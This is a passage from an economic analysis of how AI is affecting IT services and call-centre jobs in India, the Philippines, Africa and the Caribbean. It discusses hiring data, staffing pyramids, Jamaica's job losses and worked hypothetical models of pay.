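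The industry also includes more than 1,700 captive centres, according to the rating agency Brickwork, cited in IANS's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026). Walmart, Goldman Sachs and Bosch are among the foreign companies with AI teams in India. Nasscom describes captive centres and engineering research as the industry's two growth engines.

NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026) puts the sector at nearly 7% of GDP, close to the Philippine industry's 8%. If clients cut their spending on call centres by a fifth, the Philippine industry, which gets about 85% of its revenue from contact centres, would lose revenue worth about 1.4% of GDP. India would lose less than 0.3%, even if all its business process work consisted of calls.

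Having both support and software work protects India only if the two don't shrink together. A strike at phone companies or a new rule on call centres would affect support workers but not programmers, whereas AI affects both.

### Why software work is exposed too

A large part of IT services is maintenance, or keeping clients' existing software running. Workers find faults, make small changes and check that each change hasn't broken anything else. Much of this work suits a language model because the existing code shows what the software should do and tests give a clear pass or fail.

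NITI Aayog's roadmap gives the example of Rekha, a junior tester in Pune who designs and runs tests, manages test data and repeats old tests after each change. AI can do all of this. A more senior tester also analyses what the client needs and tracks faults, and AI helps with those tasks but doesn't take them over. The roadmap's other example is Aman, a first-line technical support worker in Chennai who sorts requests, sets up accounts and fixes connection problems. The roadmap concludes that AI can already replace such a worker "seamlessly", but the evidence from companies doesn't support so strong a claim. Commonwealth Bank's software, for example, failed to resolve about 15% of the enquiries that customers began in self-service messaging.

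The consulting firm BCG looked at more than 35 pilot projects and found that AI raised productivity by 15 to 25% in writing, documenting and testing code. The gain was at most 10% in working out requirements and deploying software. Across the whole development process it was 10 to 20%, although it could reach 50 to 60% for simple applications. Coding models have improved a lot since those pilots, so the gains are probably larger now.

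AI may also bring support work to India. According to the roadmap, global vendors are moving jobs there from the United States and nearby countries, helped by software that translates speech or softens accents. American-sounding English has been one of the Philippines' main advantages, so some of the work India gains could come from the Philippines.

For 2031, the roadmap gives a range of 1.8 to 3.1 million customer service jobs and 6 to 10 million technology jobs, compared with 7.5 to 8 million technology jobs in 2023. The high figures depend on the government, companies and universities acting on its recommendations. BCG and Nasscom helped write the roadmap, and managers from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and Teleperformance advised on it. The range is therefore more useful as an indication of the industry's uncertainty than as a forecast.

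### What Nasscom expects to shrink and grow

In November 2026 Nasscom published a study titled "AI will reshape, not replace, IT services and BPM businesses in India". Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026) reports the study's main findings.

| Service line | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintenance | Traditional market shrinks, affecting entry-level roles | AI does routine code analysis and testing |
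| Running clients' infrastructure | Less routine work, some new work | Automation, but also demand for custom AI systems and monitoring |
| Call centres | "Structural pressure" | Self-service and AI agents take routine enquiries |
| Replacing outdated systems | Grows | AI makes the upgrades faster and cheaper |
| Custom software for smaller businesses | Grows | More of them can afford it |
| Cybersecurity and AI governance | Grows | Companies need specialists to run AI safely |

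NITI Aayog's roadmap placed infrastructure work among the areas AI would affect least, with gains below 10%. Nasscom now counts routine infrastructure work as a shrinking market.

Nasscom also finds that growth in revenue "is decoupling from increase in headcount". Its February figures fit this, with revenue up 6.1% in the year to March 2026 and employment up 2.3%. That gap of 3.8 percentage points is far wider than the Philippines' 0.6 points in 2025, though here too a shift towards better-paid work could explain part of it.

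According to the study, the industry has entered a reset of 12 to 18 months, which would end between late 2027 and mid-2028. During this period, AI narrows India's labour-cost advantage, competition increases and some clients take work in-house. Nasscom expects moderate growth until the reset ends and a new growth cycle afterwards. However, Nasscom had already called 2025 a reset, according to Shrikanth G. The term "reset" implies that growth will return to its old rate, but the study's finding about headcount gives little reason to expect this for jobs.

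Nasscom sounded more optimistic in June. In IANS's *AI to Expand India's IT Sector Role, Not Reduce It* (2026), it said AI would strengthen the industry and could add $300 to $400 billion to worldwide spending on technology services by 2030. India has about a fifth of the world market, so it would receive $60 to $80 billion of that if it kept that share. But clients have not yet committed this money, and Indian companies earned only $10 to $12 billion from AI services in the year to March 2026.

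Nasscom represents more than 3,500 member companies and lists building "the industry narrative" among its tasks. In the month of the study, it also asked the government for a three-year AI support scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Such an association benefits from describing a threat as serious but survivable with help. Its warning about call centres and maintenance deserves more weight than its list of growing markets, because it could put off investors and recruits by giving that warning.

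### Crisil's less hopeful outlook

In July 2026, Crisil Ratings, which judges whether Indian companies can repay their debts, forecast that IT services companies' revenue would grow 1 to 3% in the current financial year and 2 to 4% in the next, according to The Tribune's *Indian IT services growth to stay muted at 1-3% amid AI disruption*. Crisil expects little net hiring in either year. Medium-sized companies should grow faster, in the high single digits.

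A month later, Brickwork forecast 6% growth. The two forecasts probably cover different groups of companies, since Brickwork's figures match Nasscom's for the whole industry, while Crisil looked at IT services companies. If both are right, much of the growth is happening outside the large vendors.

Crisil and Nasscom agree that AI is weakening the link between revenue and jobs, but Crisil doesn't present this as a phase. In Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026), Crisil director Aditya Jhaver says five or six people with AI may now complete work that used to take ten. To keep all ten employed, the workload would have to grow by 67 to 100%, which would take 17 to 23 years at 3% annual growth or five to seven years at 10%. If productivity rose by only the 10 to 20% seen in BCG's pilots, 3% annual growth would restore the jobs in three to six years. Jhaver's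 figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and the gain across the whole industry is probably somewhere between his figure and BCG's.

### Hiring at the five largest companies

TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra publish their headcounts every quarter. Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26* gives the combined changes for the last three financial years, and *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) covers the latest six months.

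| Period | Net change at the five companies | Net change across the industry (Nasscom) |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2024 | more than −69,000 | |
| Year to March 2025 | +12,718 | +133,000 |
| Year to March 2026 | −6,981 | +135,000 |
| April to September 2026 | +16,055 | |

The counts vary a little. IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* reports that headcount fell by 7,389 in the latest full year, and Outlook Business counts about 60,000 jobs lost between April 2023 and June 2024.

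TCS alone accounts for the fall in the year to March 2026. Its workforce shrank by 23,460 to 584,519, a total that TCS (2026) confirms, while the other four companies together grew by about 16,500. Infosys, one of the four, added 5,016 (Zee Business, 2026).

TCS hired about 44,000 graduates that year, slightly more than its usual 40,000 (TelecomTalk, 2026), so its reductions were not simply a matter of software replacing beginners. Among all other staff, departures must have exceeded hiring by about 67,000. People Matters' *TCS workforce shrinks by 24,000 in FY26, says layoffs over* reports that voluntary exits were most common in middle and senior roles. TCS also had its highest operating margin in four years, at 25%, which fits Nasscom's point that a company can do well without adding staff.

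TCS started the current financial year with only 25,000 graduate offers, and chief executive K. Krithivasan said further hiring would depend on demand (Malik, 2026, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*). About 24,000 graduates had joined by the end of September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). TCS's graduate intake will fall by 43% from last year if it makes no more offers, but by only 9% if it reaches its usual 40,000.

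Infosys aims to hire 20,000 graduates this year. HCLTech hired 6,136 between July and September, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026), so a single quarter is a poor guide to graduate hiring. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said campus hiring across the industry "has come down significantly", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

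Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, is not convinced by the recovery since April. He told Das that the five companies would add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people this year, which he called a record low for the decade. It can't be a record low, since an increase of even 13,000 would be the largest in four years. His broader point, that demand hasn't recovered, has better support. Crisil expects slow growth for two more years, and the 16,055 new jobs are only about 1% of the companies' combined workforce.

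### The staffing pyramid

Indian IT companies have traditionally put many beginners under a few experienced engineers and billed the client for everyone's hours. A hypothetical team of ten has six beginners paid $5,000 a year, three mid-level engineers paid $15,000 and one senior engineer paid $35,000. The client pays $20 an hour for each person. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the team brings in $360,000 and costs $110,000 in pay. If mid-level engineers did the beginners' work, pay would rise to $170,000 while revenue stayed the same.

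Now suppose software does the work of two beginners. If the vendor bills by the hour, it saves $10,000 in pay but loses $72,000 in billings. Under a fixed price, it would keep the $10,000. *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and that vendors increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours.

NITI Aayog's roadmap describes three ways the pyramid could change. Every layer could shrink in proportion. Beginners could become more productive, while the layers above them stay much the same and manage the code that AI writes. In the most drastic version, software takes over most of the bottom layer's work and the remaining staff supervise the software.

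Cutting beginner jobs saves money immediately but leaves fewer people to become experienced staff later. A larger hypothetical company normally hires 1,000 graduates a year, and 13% of its staff leave each year, about the rate at TCS. People count as beginners for their first five years, mid-level for the next five and senior for the five after that. The company therefore has about 3,860 beginners, 1,920 mid-level staff and 960 seniors. It then halves its graduate intake for three years and uses software to do the work the missing beginners would have done.

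| Year | Graduates hired | Beginners missing | Pay saved on beginners | Mid-level staff missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | $2.5 million | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,313 | $6.6 million | 0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 994 | $5.0 million | 0 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 616 | $3.1 million | 249 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 | 655 |

For five years the company sees only savings. By year eight it lacks about a third of its mid-level staff, although it went back to normal hiring four years earlier. The shortage then moves up to senior staff, and hiring more graduates can't fix it because they need years to gain the experience.

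The company can recruit experienced people from its rivals instead. If it pays them 30% more than its own staff, replacing the missing mid-level workers costs an extra $13 million over the years the gap lasts, and replacing the missing seniors costs another $15 million. It saved about $29 million on beginners, so it roughly breaks even, not counting the cost of the software. A manager who expects to move on within five years would probably cut the beginner jobs.

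If every company stops training graduates and recruits experienced people instead, there will be too few experienced people to recruit, and the 30% premium will rise. A company that keeps training graduates risks losing them to companies that have stopped, so each has a reason to leave the training to others.

The shortage of experienced engineers may never happen, because AI may also reduce the need for them or help beginners learn faster, as it did in the American support study. But the workers in that study still did the work themselves. A beginner who never tests or repairs code has fewer chances to learn what a senior engineer needs to know, unless the employer finds another way to teach it.

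### Weak demand after the pandemic

The large job losses of 2023 and 2024 followed a hiring boom. Large IT companies added a record 270,000 people in the year to March 2022, according to Crisil Ratings (2022), as clients rushed to move their business online. The following year, net hiring dropped to about 96,000, Jhaver says.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Crisil Ratings' *IT services cos revenue growth to plunge 700-900 bps in fiscal 2024* (2023) forecast that revenue growth would fall from 18–20% to 10–12% because of economic and banking troubles abroad. Growth actually fell below 5%, and by December 2023 headcount was down about 4% in a year. Crisil Ratings (2024) linked the fall in headcount to weak revenue growth and clients' caution about technology spending. Most of this correction can be explained without AI, because companies had hired for a boom that ended.

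Weak demand now explains less of the slowdown in hiring than it did. Crisil still cites cautious clients in the United States and Europe, but also AI as a reason for price cuts and renegotiated contracts. TCS signed contracts worth $40.7 billion in the year its workforce shrank. AI can also reduce hiring without automating anyone's job. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, partly attributes weaker hiring to the rising cost of AI and data centres, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu's IT Hiring Concerns*.

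### Work moving into captive centres

In the year to March 2026, the five largest companies lost about 7,000 jobs while the industry gained 135,000, so other employers must have added about 142,000. That figure is approximate because the five companies' totals include staff outside India. Some of the new jobs were at smaller vendors, but captive centres probably account for a large share.

If a bank ends a contract with Infosys and gives the same work to 100 people at its own office in Bengaluru, Infosys loses 100 jobs but total employment in India stays the same. Someone tracking only the large vendors could mistake this for automation. Automation can also encourage clients to take work in-house, since a team of 40 engineers using AI may be easier for a client to run itself than the 70 it once needed. Nasscom's November study lists clients taking work in-house among the features of the reset.

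Captive centres are a weaker explanation for the decline in entry-level jobs for graduates. Demand for technology workers in India rose by 10% in a year while entry-level IT roles declined, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). If work had only moved from vendors to captive centres, the number of entry-level workers should have stayed about the same, unless the centres prefer people the vendors have already trained. That preference is quite likely, because about 70% of new centres put AI among their three main skill needs. Captive centres can therefore keep total employment growing while graduates find it harder to get a first job.

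### American visas and taxes

Almost 60% of India's technology services exports go to the United States. NITI Aayog lists tighter visa rules among the industry's problems, along with the higher cost of H-1B visas, which American employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. Both make it more expensive to send an Indian engineer to a client's office. The vendor can instead hire an American, use a subcontractor or have the engineer work from India. If the engineer works from India, the vendor charges less and its revenue falls, but employment in India rises. TCS used more subcontractors between July and September, in India as well as abroad, and its chief financial officer said visa costs were only part of the reason.

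A tax on outsourcing would affect work done in India more directly. A 2025 US Senate bill proposed a 25% tax on payments to foreign workers and companies for services that benefit American consumers. At the prices of the hypothetical vendor used earlier, the tax would raise the annual cost of an offshore worker from $20,000 to $25,000, still far below the $60,000 for an onshore one. Few clients would bring the work home for that reason alone, but software that does the same work for $22,000 a year would become cheaper than the offshore worker.

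## Smaller and newer call-centre economies in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean

Jamaica's outsourcing industry has lost between a fifth and a third of its jobs since 2023–24, depending on the estimate. South Africa's industry added more jobs serving foreign clients in 2025 than in any year since 2018. Companies that outsource to either country can buy the same software, so AI alone can't explain the difference.

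| Country | Outsourcing workers | Change since 2023 | Main foreign clients | Place in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | about 176,000 serving foreign clients, end of 2025 | about +47,000 | English-speaking countries, including the US and Australia | under 2% of formal jobs |
| Kenya | 35,000 to 40,000, 2025 | growing, but poorly measured | United States, Europe | a little over 1% of formal jobs |
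| Jamaica | 40,000 to 50,000, mid-2026 | −12,000 to −20,000 | United States | about 3% of all jobs |
| Colombia | no comparable recent count | unclear | United States, Spanish-speaking countries | a leading modern service export |

These counts include back-office work. Customer service makes up about 44% of African outsourcing jobs, according to research that The Exchange reports, so Kenya may have only about 16,000 support agents.

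### Growth in South Africa and Kenya

The industry's workforce in South Africa grew from 65,000 in 2019 to about 150,000 in 2024, according to its trade association, BPESA. BPESA's *Business services job opportunities on the rise* reports 26,346 new jobs for 2025, about 90% of which went to young people. That is growth of about 18%, almost the same as the annual average for the previous five years, so these figures show no slowdown since ChatGPT's release.

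ITWeb's *Why Africa's BPO future will be defined by capability, not cost* gives a much larger workforce of 270,000. That figure probably includes people who serve South African customers, since 176,000 is about two-thirds of it and the article's forecast for 2030 has nearly two-thirds of jobs serving foreign clients.

The association appears to calculate export revenue by multiplying its count of new jobs by a fixed amount, so its export figures don't independently confirm the growth. It reported 20,518 new jobs and $328 million of export revenue for 2024 (Creamer Media, *South African global business services is creating thousands of jobs*, 2025), and 8,180 jobs and $131 million for April to June 2025 (Mzekandaba, 2025). Both work out at almost exactly $16,000 per new job.

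Commonwealth Bank's cuts at Nutun eliminated hundreds of South African jobs, less than 4% of the jobs added in 2025. Foreign vendors are still investing, though not heavily. ITWeb reports that Teleperformance has committed 145 million rand for an expected 2,600 jobs. That is about $3,300 a job, compared with roughly $15,000 for NQX's expansion in the Philippine provinces, and a vendor that has spent so little can leave without losing much money.

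Kenya's figures are less reliable. The workforce estimate comes from Stealth Agents, an outsourcing company that credits it to a Kenyan trade association. According to allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0*, the government said in 2025 that outsourcing had created 19,650 jobs against a target of 10,000. That figure can't be converted into a growth rate without a start date and a count of departures. The government's plan for a million jobs in five years would require about 25 times the present workforce.

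*Why local BPO sector stands out among its regional peers* (Kamau, 2026) describes how Kenyan firms have also moved into software, accounting and data work for AI companies. Betty Maina, a former Kenyan minister, said call-centre jobs were great for beginners but "the most vulnerable to AI" in The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025).

### Jamaica's losses and its competitors' gains

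The Global Services Association of Jamaica says its census found 40,000 outsourcing jobs, down from 60,000 (Jamaica Gleaner, *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026). Page's *BPO Transition* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from about 62,000 to under 50,000 in two years. Williams's *Jamaica Call Center Sector Sheds US$220M, 5,000 Jobs* (2026) puts the loss in the year to March 2026 at 5,000.

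Hurricane Melissa hit in October 2025, when vendors normally hire for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and some clients moved work abroad. But if Page and Williams rely on the same count, at least 7,000 jobs had already been lost in 2024.

High costs are a better explanation for the early losses. Jamaica's industry earned about $900 million in 2025, and the association estimates that about $504 million of this went on wages. That averages $10,000 to $12,600 for each of the 40,000 to 50,000 workers. Stealth Agents puts the full cost of a support agent in Bogotá or Medellín at $8,000 to $12,500, and entry-level pay in the Philippines is about $4,300. The Jamaican average includes managers, so the gap for support agents is smaller. Industry leaders told Page that some contracts had gone to workers in Guatemala, Colombia and the Philippines.

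Yoni Epstein, the association's president and head of the vendor itel, says AI is not among the causes. Page replies that AI can be a cause even when one human replaces another. If clients automate part of their support, they need fewer people and may concentrate the remaining work in the countries that offer the best value. A Jamaican worker could then lose a job to a Colombian because a client in the United States automated some of its support.

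This mechanism is plausible, but Page's evidence for it is a forecast of worldwide savings and a survey of AI adoption, neither of which measures Jamaica's losses. South Africa and the Philippines both added jobs in 2025, which would have been difficult if automation had already reduced the amount of human support work worldwide. Costs and relocation therefore probably explain more of Jamaica's decline so far than AI does, although Epstein has an interest in reassuring investors.

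Colombia may have gained some of this work, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Outsourcing exports reached $512 million in the first half of 2019, and call centres supplied 57% of them, according to the government agency Colombia Productiva. The central bank, Banco de la República, also singles out contact centres among the country's modern service exports. Neither source shows how employment has changed since 2023.

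### A few clients, one market and few other jobs

In April 2026 the vendor Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Nzomo, 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*). The work was content moderation and data labelling, not customer support, but one client's decision removed about 3% of Kenya's outsourcing jobs. The same share of the Philippine industry would be more than 55,000 jobs.

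A simple model shows why having few clients matters. Suppose each client has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, and all are the same size. The expected loss is 10% of the work whether a country has 20 clients or 500. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from that average, is:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / N)

Here N is the number of clients. The result is 6.7 percentage points for 20 clients and 1.3 for 500. The country with 20 clients would lose a fifth or more of its work about once every seven or eight years, while the country with 500 would almost never lose that much. Having more clients gives less protection if they all leave for the same reason, such as a hurricane or cheaper software.

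Jamaica's workforce is also concentrated in a few vendors. At the peak, 15 to 20 companies employed about 75% of it, or roughly 2,300 to 3,100 people each on average, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Global services workforce in decline* (2026). Wayne Sinclair, then the association's president, said vendors had mostly shrunk or lost individual client projects instead of leaving the country, so the number of vendors can stay the same even when one of them cuts hundreds of jobs. Jamaica also sells mainly to the United States, so it has few other clients to turn to if American companies cut spending or Congress restricts offshoring.

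Tax-free zones can leave an industry with few local suppliers. Jamaica's outsourcing industry began in the Montego Bay Free Zone, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Private sector dominates Jamaica's BPO space, driving economic growth*. The industry's association estimates that about 80% of revenue now stays in the country, but wages make up 70% of that share, so most of the local benefit would be lost if the jobs went.

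The effect on property may take longer to appear. Owners are offering more than 245,000 square feet of large offices, according to Page, or about 8% of the space the industry occupies. That share is well below the percentage fall in jobs, perhaps because tenants are still bound by leases.

Displaced workers in Jamaica may find it harder to get other jobs than the country's 3.6% unemployment rate suggests. Employment fell by 30,100 in the year to January 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell by 3,000, according to Our Today. The labour force therefore shrank by about 33,000, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who leave it. Many of the alternative jobs are also informal or badly paid (BTI 2026).

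Jamaica's government wants to replace some call-centre work with services such as accounting and data analysis. Gyles (2026), in *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change*, points out that a 30-year-old support agent would need time and money to retrain, and can't arrange either during a layoff. Page adds that the replacement services employ fewer people and that software can also do their entry-level tasks. Hines (2026), in *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers*, reports that industry leaders expect annual earnings to return to $1 billion despite the fall in employment. Even if they are right, the displaced workers could still be without jobs.

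### Protection from rivals and from software

Workers in Jamaica and Colombia can answer American customers during the day, while workers in Manila have to do it at night. This makes recruitment easier in Jamaica and Colombia and helps them compete with the Philippines, but it gives them no advantage over AI agents, which can work at any hour.

Working in a less common language protects a call centre from vendors whose staff don't speak it. A French-speaking centre in Morocco, for example, doesn't compete with most of Manila's workforce. Language models may also perform worse in languages with little training data, which would make that work harder to automate. But translation software weakens both kinds of protection. It could help Kenyan workers serve German customers, but also let English-speaking workers elsewhere take French work from Morocco.

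Regulated work should last longer where a mistake could have serious consequences or a person has to make the decision. But working for a regulated company doesn't protect everyone. Nutun's workers, for example, lost ordinary chat work for a bank.

South Africa and Colombia can also gain when clients leave more expensive sites, but only until a cheaper country can do the work, as Jamaica has found. Low wages protect jobs from automation only while an AI agent costs more than a worker.

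### Service exports as a route to growth

Many countries grew richer by moving workers from farms to factories and later into services. Rodrik and Sandhu (2025) argue in *Servicing Development* that manufacturing now creates very few jobs in developing countries and probably can't absorb their growing workforces. Service exports seemed to offer another route, because a support centre needs educated workers, offices and good telecom connections but no factories.

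AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* argues that countries need "entry-level" industries just as young people need entry-level jobs. *AI could keep poor countries poor* makes the case more fully, arguing that factories in countries such as Bangladesh may automate before growth has made workers more educated and urban, and that AI may then remove the market for service exports before these countries are ready to sell them.

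The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that job losses in poorer countries have been limited overall but concentrated in outsourcing and information technology. It also warns about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which sell services to foreign clients in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30% in some countries. In Kenya, highly exposed services such as finance and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. That share equals almost one percentage point of growth a year in an economy growing by 5%. But many of these services have Kenyan customers, so the figure overstates what Kenya would lose if foreign clients automated.

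Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 exporters of digital services in the Philippines and Uzbekistan for *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (2025). The firms described displacement as modest, but it mostly affected junior and less skilled workers. Contact centres may have more to lose than software firms, because software firms can sell AI products, while those products compete with a contact centre's main service.

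A country with no call-centre jobs to lose may still lose the chance to build the industry. Estimates of jobs at risk miss this loss because they count only existing jobs. The World Bank puts the share at risk at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). The lower share in poorer countries is the most common reassurance, and it is good news for people there who already have jobs.

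Harvard economist Dani Rodrik's stronger reply is that most workers never depended on this route. Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, quotes him on the 1.5 billion workers whose jobs need no university education and face no competition from trade or offshoring. The Indian and Philippine industries together employ fewer than 8 million people, about 0.5% as many. Even several new industries of that size would leave most people working in shops, restaurants, transport and care.

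Rodrik therefore wants governments to raise productivity in those services. In *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (Rodrik, 2026), he argues that services have already become an engine of development. The Oman Observer's version of the column includes American figures showing annual productivity growth of 4.4% in wholesale trade and 0.2% in manufacturing. But if a shop becomes more productive by employing fewer people, the workers it no longer needs benefit only if other businesses hire them.

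This reply is convincing about jobs but less so about foreign currency. A restaurant in Kingston that serves Jamaicans doesn't earn foreign currency, whereas outsourcing is Jamaica's third-largest source of it. Local services also depend on local incomes, while exporters can grow by selling to richer countries.

AI could also increase service exports. The World Bank cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040, partly by lowering language barriers and other costs. That estimate covers all trade, and more trade in services needn't mean more human support work. Some studies of AI's effect on offshoring find gains for developing countries, some find no effect and others find losses. South Africa's growth suggests that established exporters can still expand, but a country starting now has to attract its first clients while software keeps getting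 cheaper.

### Jobs lost and jobs that never arrive

Sama's redundancy notices gave an exact number of lost jobs. If a vendor instead decides not to open a site for 1,000 people in Mombasa, nobody receives a notice. The people it would have hired may sell goods or drive motorcycle taxis, and a labour survey then counts them as employed but cannot record the jobs they would otherwise have had.

AI can greatly reduce the number of jobs an industry would have created, even while the industry grows. Suppose a country has 40,000 outsourcing workers, and without AI that number would grow by 15% a year, close to the rate Stealth Agents gives for the industry's revenue in Kenya. After five years, the country would have about 80,000 workers. If AI reduces growth to 5%, it would have 51,000. Official statistics would show 11,000 new jobs, but the country would have 29,000 fewer than it would have had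 without AI. Any estimate of these missing jobs depends on an assumption about growth without AI, which nobody can observe.

Forecasts are a poor substitute for that path. In 2023 Jamaica's investment agency expected the industry to reach 75,000 jobs in five years. The association's figure of 40,000 is 35,000 lower, because vendors cut 20,000 jobs and never created the other 15,000. But Douglas (2024) reports that the association's president at the time expected no growth because Jamaica had too few available workers, so many of the 15,000 might never have existed even without AI.

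Job advertisements can show some of the hiring that didn't happen. In South Asia, AI has reduced monthly listings by about 20% for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace, according to the World Bank. A study of 84 economies found a clear fall in listings for replaceable jobs in rich countries after ChatGPT's release, but only a small and statistically insignificant one elsewhere. Advertisements mostly come from employers already in a country, so they miss the jobs lost when a vendor decides not to open in a city such as Mombasa.

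## Pay and the value of skill in offshore support work

AI assistance makes support agents more productive, but an employer has a reason to pay them more only if they would be hard to replace. Most first-line agents in the Philippines are not hard to replace. Mylene Cabalona leads the BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), a workers' association. In an article that MEXC reposted, she recalls starting on 16,000 pesos a month in 2010 and says employers still offer many beginners 15,000 to 16,000. Philippine prices have risen by more than half since 2010.

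### Who gets the gain from faster work

If a tool lets each agent handle 15% more contacts an hour, the same work needs 13% fewer people. The hypothetical vendor from earlier charges $720 a month per worker and spends $600. A client that pays per worker would save $94 a month for each worker in the original team. If the client also buys the software, at an assumed $40 a month per user, it pays the supplier about $35 of that saving and keeps $59. If the vendor charges a fixed price per case and buys the software itself, it saves $78 in staff costs and keeps $43 after paying the supplier.

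The worker's pay is the same in both cases. Employers raise pay when they otherwise couldn't recruit or keep enough people, but about eleven people applied for each job offer in the hiring experiment at PSG. A tool that brings beginners up to speed in two months also makes a veteran cheaper to replace. Workers on piece rates are an exception. Taobao's gig workers, for example, earn a fee per chat, so working faster raises their pay until the company lowers the fee.

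Philippine vendors are moving away from hourly billing, according to Ammachchi's *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (2026), although Concentrix's accounts suggest the shift is far from complete. This matters to staff because a vendor paid a fixed price per case has a stronger reason to raise workers' targets.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) examine which part of a job software could do, whereas studies of exposure estimate how much of it software could do. They define expertise as the ability to do a particular task, and assume that people with more of it can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. They also assume that tasks come in bundles, so each worker must be able to do every task in the job that software can't.

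Automating some of a job's tasks can therefore raise or lower pay. If software does the easy tasks, pay rises because workers spend their time on the hard ones and fewer people qualify. Pay falls if software does the hard tasks, because more people can do what remains. The main example is two American office jobs that computers changed.

| Occupation | Tasks that computers took over | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
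|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly the easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly the harder ones, such as checking items against price rules | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its wording was. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost easy tasks, and the reverse happened in those that lost expert ones. Apart from this effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) summarise the prediction that employment will rise in a job that loses a quarter of its tasks, with flat or falling pay, if those tasks were expert. If the tasks were easy, pay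 will rise and employment will stay flat or fall.

Their evidence predates language models, but there is an early sign that the pattern continues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. The study found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly more for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

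The model assumes that a 10% price cut raises the amount buyers purchase by more than 10%. This assumption fits customer support badly because customers rarely pay for support, so cheaper service may bring in far fewer extra contacts. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because employers needed only so much bookkeeping. If the same is true of support, employers could need fewer agents without the scarcity that raises pay.

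### A support agent's pay under each kind of automation

A hypothetical city shows when pay would rise. Some of the people who can do support work would accept 14,000 pesos a month, others would want as much as 26,000, and the rest are spread evenly between. To fill L jobs from Q qualified people, employers have to pay:

monthly pay = 14,000 + 12,000 × L / Q

In a hypothetical labor market, 1,000 people qualify for 500 support jobs. If an AI agent settles the easier half of all contacts and the rest take 40% longer than the old average, 350 jobs remain. If AI assists the workers instead, their output rises by 15% and more people can do the work.

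| Change | Qualified people | Jobs | Monthly pay (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| AI agent takes the easy half, and few people can do the rest | 600 | 350 | 21,000 |
| AI agent takes the easy half, and most people can do the rest | 900 | 350 | 18,670 |
| AI assistance, same number of contacts | 1,600 | 435 | 17,260 |
| AI assistance, and lower costs attract more work | 1,600 | 700 | 19,250 |
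| AI agent takes the easy half and AI assistance helps with the rest | 1,200 | 304 | 17,040 |

Pay depends on the ratio of jobs to qualified people. When an AI agent removes 30% of the jobs, pay rises only if more than 30% of the qualified people can't do the remaining work. That may not happen, because some existing staff already handled the hard contacts. But without the easy contacts that beginners learn on, employers have less use for people who can't yet handle the hard ones.

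The last row is the worst for workers, and it is also quite likely because companies such as Commonwealth Bank use both kinds of software. The AI agent reduces the number of jobs, and the assistance software keeps the skills needed for the remaining jobs from becoming scarce. Suggested replies can help beginners in Nairobi as well as in Cebu, so pay could come under pressure even where the local labour market looks tight.

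### What Philippine support agents earn

The entry-level jobs at PSG paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos a month, close to the national average of 19,721 pesos for general office clerks in the official 2024 survey reported by BusinessWorld. But full-time employees in Metro Manila averaged 29,310 pesos, so the midpoint of the PSG range is 30% below the local average.

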